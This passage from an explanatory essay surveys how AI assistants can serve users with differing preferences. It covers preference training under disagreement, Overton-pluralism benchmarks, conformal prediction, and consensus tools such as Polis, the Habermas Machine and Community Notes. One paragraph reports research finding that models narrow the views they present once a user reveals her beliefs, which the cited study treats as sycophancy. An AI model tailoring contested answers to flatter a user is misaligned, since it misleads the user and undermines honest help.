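If tastes are symmetric around their average, the majority's choice between two answers is also the one with the higher average reward. Aouad and colleagues therefore change the training loss to count only which answer the majority prefers, not by how much. In tests with simulated people modelled on real ones, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The method needs no information about annotators, but it wouldn't help with the joke, because a minority with very strong feelings makes tastes asymmetric.

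Other remedies require knowing something about who made each choice. If the data contain pairs of comparisons by the same person, a method from Shirali and colleagues can estimate how much users differ on each pair of answers and partly correct DPO for it. If every type of user judges every pair, the cases in which all types agree are enough to recover the average preference exactly. The odds that all types choose the first answer rather than all choosing the second depend on the sum of their preferences, which fully reflects how strong each preference is.

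Unanimity can be very rare, however. If seven people who like the joke and three who hate it all judge it, they all reject it about once in 10,000 times and all accept it far less often. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the model directly must discard every case of disagreement to reliably find the best average. In their test on chatbot answers, three simulated types wanted different lengths, and using the unanimous cases raised DPO's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%.

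Their more practical suggestion is to fit a reward model for each type, average the scores, relabel the comparisons with that average and then run ordinary DPO. The group models from EM-DPO could supply those scores, weighted by the estimated group shares. A developer who has identified the groups can therefore choose between using the average and minimizing the largest regret. With only anonymous comparisons, the developer gets the Borda count by default.

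## Answering with a spread of perspectives

An assistant can put several answers into one reply, rather than giving everybody the same single answer as a compromise policy does. The user, who usually knows what she wants, can then choose. In the Lisbon example, this spread was the best reply when the assistant was unsure of the user's group and couldn't ask.

Some researchers recommend a spread of perspectives for a different reason: people should see reasonable views they don't hold. When the assistant knows nothing about the user, both reasons favour the same reply. Once it learns something about her, the reasons can conflict.

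### Which answers count as reasonable

Sorensen and colleagues base their definition of Overton pluralism on a distinction between correct and reasonable answers. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains every pair of a query $x$ and a reasonable answer $y$, the Overton window is

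$$W(x) = \{y : (x,y) \in \mathcal{R}\}$$

A model $M$ is Overton-pluralistic if its reply to a query $x$ contains every reasonable answer, as a list or a synthesis, and no unreasonable ones. In symbols, $M(x) = W(x)$, where $W(x)$ is the set of reasonable answers to $x$.

The window depends on the question and on a population, but not on who is asking. An assistant that offers a spread because it is unsure about the user needs a different set, the answers this user might want. For the Lisbon traveller, that could be just two plans, even if people consider other ways of seeing the city reasonable.

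Whoever builds the system decides which answers count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, clustering the responses, and keeping the clusters that enough people call reasonable. A developer could also exclude answers directly, for example on safety grounds, or rely on experts, which is hard to do at scale. Survey results also depend on the population chosen, because a view that is common in one country may be rare in another. Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria, and all four treated their population as a whole rather than comparing coverage between countries or demographic subgroups.

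### Modular Pluralism

In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) built an early system for writing such answers. They trained six copies of a small language model, each on either news or social media from the left, centre or right. Each of these community models comments on the user's request, and a larger main model merges the comments into one reply. The choice of sources largely determines which views can appear. The researchers acknowledge that someone could add a model trained on a hateful fringe community.

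The test used a dataset of everyday situations, each with a list of relevant values. A second model checked how many of those values each reply reflected. On average, the system raised coverage by 68.5%, but from a low level. With the six community models, replies reflected 15% of the values when the main model was Llama 2 13B and 29% when it was ChatGPT. Adding models trained on the cultures of different continents raised these figures to 25% and 38%.

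After the merging step, on average only 51% of the community models' comments could be traced in the final reply, and 34% of the reply's sentences matched none of the comments. A group's views could therefore be missing from the answer even when the group had its own model.

Later comparisons suggest that the extra models are unnecessary. *VITAL* (2025) found that, on health questions, instructing a model to be pluralistic gave better coverage than using the community models. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), Fu, Son and Bogunovic rebuilt the system with a newer main model, Qwen3-14B. Its average coverage score was 39.2, the same as GPT-5.4 with an instruction alone.

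### Asking people whether an answer represents them

A language model wrote the perspectives in Fu and colleagues' test, and people only reviewed them. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, instead asked people whether they felt represented. They recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were about political issues and 45 were about topics such as work, religion and family.

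Each participant did three things for each of three random questions:

1. She wrote her own view in a few sentences.
2. She rated answers from eight models on how far they represented her perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. She voted on at least ten other participants' statements.

The researchers grouped participants by their votes, much as Polis does. An answer covers a group if the group's average rating is at least 4. If $W(x)$ is now the set of groups found for question $x$, the coverage of model $M$ is

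$$\text{Coverage}(M,x) = \frac{1}{|W(x)|}\sum_{y \in W(x)} \mathbf{1}\{y \in M(x)\}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a group that the answer covers and 0 otherwise. The Overton score is the average over all questions. A weighted version counts each group in proportion to its size.

The unweighted and weighted scores can differ widely. In an example from a poster by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which uses a question about carbon emissions, 49 of 60 participants wanted strict rules, 3 wanted a balance with economic growth and 8 wanted no regulation. The answer from o4-mini favored strict rules and covered only the first group, so it scored 0.33 unweighted (one of three groups) and 0.82 weighted (49 of 60 participants). The answer from Llama 4 Maverick favored balance and covered only the second group, so it scored 0.33 unweighted and 0.05 weighted.

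| Model | All questions | All, weighted by group size | Political | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
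| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |
| *Covering one group per question* | *0.169* | – | – | – |
| *Covering only the largest group* | – | *0.524* | – | – |
| *Best of the eight answers for each group* | *0.687* | *0.768* | – | – |

The overall ranking means little, because only Gemma's unweighted score differs significantly from the average. The weighted scores are more informative. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.524, and seven of the eight models scored lower. They often failed to satisfy even the largest group, although Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the reason may be noisier ratings within large groups.

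The maximum score of 1.0 is not a sensible target, though they emphasise how far every model is from it. On a question about gay conversion therapy, the published scores imply that two groups contained 50 of the 61 participants and the other eleven groups contained one person each. The unweighted score counts each of those eleven people as much as a group of dozens, although one person is hardly a significant swath of the population. The weighted score avoids this problem, but as the carbon example shows, a model can do well on it by committing to the majority view.

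Collecting human ratings for every new model is slow, so the researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings on the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results when predictions replace one model's ratings at a time and the other seven models keep their human ratings. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. Developers should therefore be wary of using the predictions to choose between models.

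Fu and colleagues used another automated version with a different judge and an altered prompt, so their scores aren't comparable with the human ones. GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 when told to present several perspectives. Qwen3-8B scored 0.337 with the same kind of instruction and 0.428 after reinforcement learning that rewarded coverage. A small model can therefore learn to present several perspectives nearly as well as a large one, at least by that judge's scores.

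### How many versions to include

If the aim is to serve a single user whose group is uncertain, the assistant can use the group probabilities to decide how many answers to list. Suppose the probabilities are 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, and the developer wants at least a 90% chance of including the user's group. The two most likely groups add up to only 85%, so the assistant needs to include the third, which brings the total to 95%. If one group had a probability of 0.92, the assistant would give only that group's answer.

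The 90% target ignores how much an extra version burdens the reader. Suppose a version gains $G$ points for members of its group and takes $c$ points from every reader. Adding it is worthwhile when

$$p_g\,G > c$$

For a short email, $G$ might be 6 and $c$ might be 0.5. The assistant should then include groups above 8.3%, which again means three versions. For a long itinerary, $c$ might be 2, so only groups above 33% would qualify and the assistant should send one plan. If missing a group would be dangerous, as with a severe allergy, $G$ is much larger and the assistant should include even a 5% group.

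Both rules also depend on a sensible list of groups. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, found that language models tend to overestimate the number of viewpoints. If an assistant split the 10% group into two groups of 5%, neither would pass the 8.3% cutoff, and people who could have shared one version would get none.

### Conformal prediction

If the probabilities are too confident, the 90% list will include the user's group less than 90% of the time. Conformal prediction corrects for this using held-out users, people whose group is known but whom the developer didn't use to build the assistant. A simple form works as follows:

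1. The developer takes, say, 999 held-out users and records the probability that the assistant gave to each one's true group.
2. She sorts these numbers and takes the 100th lowest as the cutoff.
3. For a new user, the assistant lists every group whose probability is at least the cutoff.

If the new user comes from the same population, her number is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The list omits her group only if her number is among the lowest 100, so it includes the group at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the probabilities are poorly calibrated, but poor probabilities make the lists longer. If the cutoff is 0.08, the user in the example gets three versions. An overconfident assistant gives low probabilities to more true groups, which might lower the cutoff to 0.04, and she would then get all four.

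The 90% is an average over all users and over the possible samples of held-out users. With 999 held-out users, the actual rate will usually be within two percentage points of 90%, but with 99 it could easily be off by six. The guarantee also no longer holds if new users differ from the held-out ones, for example if the developer collected the sample in winter and summer users want different things.

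Averaging over users can hide complete failure for a small group. Suppose 5% of users belong to a group that the assistant always places below the cutoff, so they never see a version meant for them. If the lists include the right version for 95% of the other users, overall coverage is still just above 90%.

A developer can prevent this by computing a separate cutoff for each group from its own held-out members. At least 90% of the small group's members will then find their group on the list. But with fewer than nine held-out members, no cutoff above zero can guarantee that rate, so the assistant has to include the group every time, and other users have to read more versions they don't need. Separate cutoffs can't help the business traveller who belongs to none of the listed groups.

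The guarantee also covers only the list of groups, not the text the assistant writes from it. If the writing step lost about half the views, as the merging step in Modular Pluralism did, a list that included the right group for 90% of users would produce replies that reflected the views of only about 46% of users.

### Length and false balance

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that alignment training already shifts models towards longer responses that combine what the model would otherwise have spread across several. Rewarding coverage can lengthen answers further. When Fu and colleagues rewarded a small model for coverage but not for distinct perspectives, its answers kept getting longer. With both rewards, length levelled off and coverage was no lower, so the extra length was unnecessary.

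Coverage scores may therefore be higher for longer answers. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses the measure to assess statements meant to bridge political factions, and warns that longer texts could inflate the scores. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the effect of verbosity on people's ratings to future work.

Presenting a spread of answers can do more harm on factual questions. An answer can meet the definition of reasonable because many people believe it, even if the evidence is against it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen range of answers could lead to false balance, in which a model presents a settled matter as an open dispute. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but noted in 2024 that models struggled to do so.

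Group probabilities can't replace that support, because the chance that a user wants an answer is not evidence that the answer is true. Suppose good trials have found that a herbal remedy doesn't work, but 30% of people who ask about it hope to hear that it does. The assistant shouldn't give 30% of its reply to the claim that the remedy works. It can still vary its tone and level of detail between groups, for example by explaining the trials more gently.

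Poole-Dayan and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by choosing questions that don't depend on factual recall. On factual questions, their score would reward false balance, since people with a mistaken belief presumably feel best represented by an answer that endorses it.

Covering more views also may not make a model look more impartial. On the political questions, participants in a separate study tended to see models with higher coverage as more slanted. The correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41, but with only seven models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about a third of the time.

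### Answers that describe a view without serving it

An answer can mention a group's view without giving its members anything they can use. Feng and colleagues complain that models told to be pluralistic often fall back on a template of "on one hand" and "on the other". A luxury traveller who reads that some visitors prefer a private guide still doesn't know which guide to book. The Overton benchmark doesn't detect this problem, because participants rated whether an answer represented their perspective, not whether it helped them do anything.

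Modular Pluralism's coverage tests and the Overton benchmark both use opinions or moral situations, so they provide little evidence about requests for a finished product. Someone who asks for an email to her landlord can send only one version, but a firm draft and a friendly one may still be useful because she can read both in a minute. Three complete travel itineraries would be tiresome to read, and an assistant that books hotels can't sensibly book the hotels for all three.

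The best evidence for listing several answers comes from very short answers, such as the list of Santa actors in the REVOIR experiments. For longer work, the assistant can vary only the parts the groups disagree on, for example by writing one Lisbon plan with two hotels and two dinners to choose from. It can also describe each version in a line and write out the one the user picks, which is a form of clarifying question.

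### Putting the likeliest version first

Ordering the versions from most to least probable reduces how much users read if they stop at the version that suits them. A user whose probabilities of belonging to four groups are 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 would read 1.65 versions on average, compared with 2.5 in a random order. The assistant could also give each view space in proportion to its probability, but the least likely group would then get 20 words of a 400-word reply.

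One objection to ordering the versions is that it brings back the guess the spread was meant to avoid. The first version works as a default, some users won't read past it, and members of the smallest group always find theirs last. If the ordering rests on a stereotype, the user may not notice. I think this objection is decisive against dividing the space by probability but much weaker against ordering, because a user whose version comes fourth has to scroll, whereas she wouldn't have received it at all if the assistant had committed to one version.

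An assistant can offer a spread of perspectives because it doesn't know the user's views, or to help her think through a contested question. The second reason can still apply after it learns her views. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models cover fewer views once the user reveals what she believes, and treats this as sycophancy. Narrowing the answer to suit the user's taste is good service when she wants a hotel, but when she asks about the death penalty, she may want help thinking rather than agreement, and her politics are a poor reason to drop or demote the opposing case. For such questions, the assistant can order the views by the strength of the evidence, or at random, without using its guess about her.

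## Answering with a position that every group can accept

A consensus answer takes a single position that members of every group find acceptable, instead of presenting a spread of perspectives. It can differ from the answer most people prefer and from the answer with the highest average approval, because one group may reject either of those.

Suppose people vote on statements about parking in their city, and their votes divide them into two groups, A and B.

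| Approval in A / in B | Average, equal groups | Average, if A is 80% of people | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 40% | 65% | 80% | 0.36 | 40% |
| 65% / 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 | 65% |
| 100% / 45% | 72.5% | 89% | 0.45 | 45% |

With equal groups, the average can't separate the first two statements, although most of group B rejects the first. If A is much larger, the average clearly favours the first. Polis, the voting platform that Anthropic used to collect rules for an AI system, instead multiplies the approval rates $p_g$ of the groups it has found:

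$$C(s) = \prod_g p_g(s)$$

This is Polis's group-aware consensus score for statement $s$. The formula doesn't include group size, so a large group can't outvote a small one that rejects the statement. Polis adds one agreeing and one non-agreeing vote to each group's tally to avoid extreme scores when a group has cast few votes.

The product penalises lopsided support but doesn't rule it out. The third statement scores highest, although 55% of group B don't approve of it. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the lower of the two approval rates, which is maximin applied to approval. The paper also mentions a score that adds the product of the two rejection rates to the product of the two approval rates. A developer looking for acceptable answers should avoid this score, because a statement that 95% of each group rejects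 would score 0.91, while the statement with 65% approval in both would score 0.55.

Ordinary training can favour the majority more strongly than an average would. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before they fit a reward model. A split of 51 to 49 then counts the same as a split of 95 to 5, and the reward model ranks answers by how many head-to-head comparisons they win.

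### Writing statements that a group will accept

Polis can rank only the statements that participants submit. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a language model to write new ones. They recruited 3,211 people in Britain, in 746 small groups, to discuss questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The finished system works in four steps:

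1. Each member of the group writes a short opinion.
2. A language model reads the question and the opinions, and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model reads one member's opinion and one candidate, and predicts how much that member would agree. It does this for every member and every candidate.
4. A welfare function combines the predictions, and the group sees the candidate with the highest total.

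The welfare functions come from the same family as the one Park and colleagues used. This family ranges from the average score to the score of the worst-off person. In a separate experiment, switching between the functions did not reliably change the average agreement or the lowest. Maximising the average already raised the strongest dissenter's agreement compared with simpler models, which may have left little for the other functions to improve.

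In more than 70% of comparisons, participants preferred the system's statements to those of a model that had only received instructions. About half of the discussions began with members on both sides of the question. In 41% of those, the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind developed this system into the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of it with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five. The main change was to replace the welfare function with a simulated election. The reward model predicts how each member would rank the candidate statements, and a voting rule combines the rankings. The system therefore doesn't have to assume that one person's strong agreement equals another's, and members gain less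 by exaggerating.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares candidate statements two at a time. A statement wins if it beats each of the others by majority vote. If no statement does, the method compares chains of pairwise victories. Near-copies of a statement can't split its vote, which matters when a language model writes all the candidates.

Suppose the candidates are a firm yes, a firm no and a compromise. If two members want yes, two want no and the fifth wants the compromise, the compromise beats each of the others by three votes to two. But if three members want yes, the firm yes wins, however much the other two dislike it. The voting rule doesn't protect the minority by itself, so that protection has to come from the candidates the model writes and from what happens after the first vote.

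After the simulated election, members rank several of the leading candidate statements themselves and write critiques of the winner. The machine uses the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques to write new candidates for another round of voting. Across three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether members liked it only because they had put more work into it, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Members ranked revisions that took their critiques into account above revisions that ignored them.

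To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six. In each group, one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and this comparison had no round of critiques. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

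### Division and the minority's share

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the share of group members on the minority side of a question from the share on the majority side. A group split four to one scores 60 points, and a unanimous group scores 100. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. In one set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Scores didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly after seeing the human mediators' winning statements, so the cause may be mediation in general.

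To see whose views the statements reflected, the researchers converted each text into numbers and placed it on a line between agreement and disagreement. Minorities averaged 29% of the members in divided groups. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. On a scale from −1 (the minority's position) to +1 (the majority's), the statements moved from 0.42 to 0.28.

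Members' own views, however, shifted toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%, so a minority can win more favorable wording and still lose supporters.

Another 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, discussed nine questions in an online citizens' assembly. Their agreement with the statements was similarly high. There was some evidence that views shifted in the same direction across groups on five questions, but views on Brexit did not change.

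### What later work adds

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed most to the machine's success. The election depends on good predictions of what each member wants. The machine's reward model, built on an old and fairly small language model, did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro given only instructions.

That may help explain a weaker result for the method with small open models. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), writing more candidates did not clearly improve the results. On one automatic measure, where lower is better, the method scored 15.5 with one candidate and 15.6 with 50. Choosing the best of several candidates by a different criterion gave better scores. The models and the measure of success both differed from those in the original experiment,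 so this was not a repeat of it.

Other critics question the goal or the reasons for people's approval. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* covers a 2025 letter to *Science* in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may have trusted the machine because they thought it more objective than it was. Someone has to choose the voting rule and the training data, and those choices affect which statement wins. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and his co-authors had already answered a similar worry by saying that a group statement can report lasting disagreement, and that members may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion.

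### Community Notes and agreement without group labels

On the social network X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. The system, called Community Notes, shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. It doesn't ask anyone for their politics or sort them into groups. Instead, it fits a model to the whole table of ratings, a technique called matrix factorisation. The original version, which Wojcik and colleagues described in *Birdwatch* (2022), predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

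$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall level of ratings and $i_u$ is how generous the rater is. The product $f_u f_n$ is high when the rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant, and negative when they conflict. The note's intercept, $i_n$, is the approval that remains after the model accounts for the other terms. The system learns every number from the ratings, so the viewpoint is whatever single dimension best explains who agrees with whom. In practice, this dimension often resembles the political divide between left and right.

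This example shows why the intercept measures approval across viewpoints. Suppose ratings are 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, $\mu$ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are +1 or −1. If all raters on both sides find a note helpful, viewpoint can't explain its ratings, so its intercept is about 0.5. If only people on the +1 side have rated it, the same approval could reflect either its quality or its slant. The fitting procedure penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large slants, so it attributes five sixths of the approval to slant. This leaves an intercept of 0.08, far below the 0.40 that the original system required for display.

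The intercept corrects for having more raters on one side, but it works like an average of the two sides, whereas Polis multiplies their rates of agreement. If 90% of one side and 40% of the other find a note helpful, the model predicts 0.65 for a rater midway between them, and the note's intercept is 0.15. A note that 65% of each side finds helpful has the same intercept. X's published code therefore has a separate filter for notes with a strong slant.

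Waiting for agreement leaves many posts without a note. De, Bakker and colleagues reported in *Supernotes* (2025) that no note won enough support to appear on 91% of the posts for which someone had proposed one. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that introducing Community Notes reduced engagement with misleading posts, and suggested that the notes arrived too late, after most of the spread had happened. Tessler, Evans and colleagues mention early evidence that a tool like the Habermas Machine can write better notes, which might help more posts get one.

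An assistant can't wait hours for ratings, and most of its answers go to one person. The method would suit answers that many users receive, such as a standard explanation of a disputed law. A developer could also fit a reward model with separate terms for quality and viewpoint, then train the assistant on the quality term. This approach would still miss any division that the viewpoint term doesn't capture, such as one between young and old users who share the same politics.

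### Empty answers

The easiest way to satisfy everybody is to say very little. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that their machine might produce "short, bland statements" if it were used with large groups and optimised for endorsement, although its statements for small groups were informative.

Vagueness doesn't seem to help a statement win support across groups, though. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues asked simulated raters whether each statement permitted or prohibited particular actions, and treated more disagreement among the raters as a sign of more ambiguity. In four Polis consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria, ambiguous statements did no better than clearer ones at winning support from both opinion groups.

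They also examined the Habermas Machine's statements for groups that began divided. When a statement was more ambiguous, fewer members strongly agreed and more were neutral or slightly agreed, but opposition hardly changed. Vague wording apparently made supporters less enthusiastic without persuading opponents.

These are only correlations, and the simulated raters are an imperfect substitute for people. On 20 university policies about speech, their ambiguity scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with human raters' scores. Still, an assistant could adapt the method to check a consensus answer before sending it, by listing a few actions the user might take and testing whether the answer rules any of them out. If a user asks whether to lend their brother money, "Consider both your savings and your relationship with your brother" would fail this check because it's compatible with every decision.

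### Absent groups and lasting disagreement

A consensus covers only the groups that took part. If 90% of each of two groups approve of a statement, but only 5% of an unsampled third group would, the product of the approval rates is 0.81 without the third group and 0.04 with it. A statement with 70% approval in all three groups would have a product of 0.34, making it a much better choice. Recruitment can reduce this problem, but even the large sample used to train the Habermas Machine had too few people over 65.

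A developer might fill the gap with simulated people. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives write and rank statements on behalf of the people they represent, which spares those people most of the reading. But those representatives have interacted with their users, while a simulated group would be a model's guess about people nobody has consulted. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gives a reason for caution, although the task did not involve values. The earlier comparison with American survey data similarly found that models made demographic groups look more uniform than they are. Simulated groups could therefore approve a statement that the real ones would reject.

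Sometimes a group has no shared position. Even after using the Habermas Machine, most groups in the set with 39% unanimity still had members on both sides. Averaging can then produce a position that nobody holds, as when half of a group wants to abolish a tax and the other half wants to double it. The system can still show where people agree and differ. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a developer could prompt the Habermas Machine to highlight disagreement instead of consensus. An assistant that did the same would go back to presenting a range of perspectives.

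A statement that everyone accepts can also be false. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so if everyone in a group shares a mistaken belief about a medicine, the statement it writes may repeat that belief.

### Consensus for a single user

All these systems write for many people at once. A group needs one statement because its members have to act together, and readers of a post all see the same note. But someone planning her own trip to Lisbon doesn't need a plan that other travellers would accept. In the earlier payoff table, the consensus plan never had the highest expected utility.

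Bakker and colleagues' experiment suggests what the user might lose. For some statements, the researchers secretly withheld one or two members' opinions from the model. Those members agreed with the statements about half a point less on a seven-point scale than the members whose opinions the model had read, although they rated the quality about the same. A new user who has not said what she thinks is in the same position as the omitted members. The loss could be larger for someone whose views are unlike those of the people consulted.

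Even high agreement wouldn't show that a statement makes good advice. In two thirds of discussions, participants in the Habermas Machine experiments said the final statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion. But they had written opinions and critiques first, and nobody had to make a personal decision based on the result.

A consensus answer suits a single user when it is only slightly worse than the answer most people prefer, and that preferred answer would do great harm to the others. Suppose a recipe with peanuts is worth 8 points to most people and −50 to the 2% who are allergic, while a version without peanuts is worth 7 to everyone. The expected values are 6.84 with peanuts and 7 without, so the assistant should leave them out even though it's 98% sure that the user could eat them. It could also ask about allergies, but the recipe without peanuts is safe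 even if she forgets to mention a guest's allergy. A consensus answer is also useful when the user is writing for other people, for example when she wants a message to neighbours whose opinions she doesn't know.

None of these systems estimates a user's group and falls back on a consensus answer when its confidence is low. The Habermas Machine looks for common ground every time, and Polis and Community Notes score every statement or note the same way. The closest proposal, from Tessler, Evans and colleagues, is to ask a participant for more information when the reward model's prediction of what that person wants is very uncertain. ChatGPT's age prediction does fall back when its confidence is low, but to the stricter rules meant for teenagers, which many adults wouldn't choose.

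A developer could test consensus answers on users who are about equally likely to belong to each group, randomly giving each user a consensus answer, a spread of answers, a question or the answer for the most likely group. Ratings from each group would show whether the consensus answer protects anyone whom the spread or the question would not. The test should include both matters of taste and requests where a wrong answer is dangerous. Based on the payoffs, consensus would probably do worse than the other options on most matters of taste but could do better when a wrong answer is dangerous.
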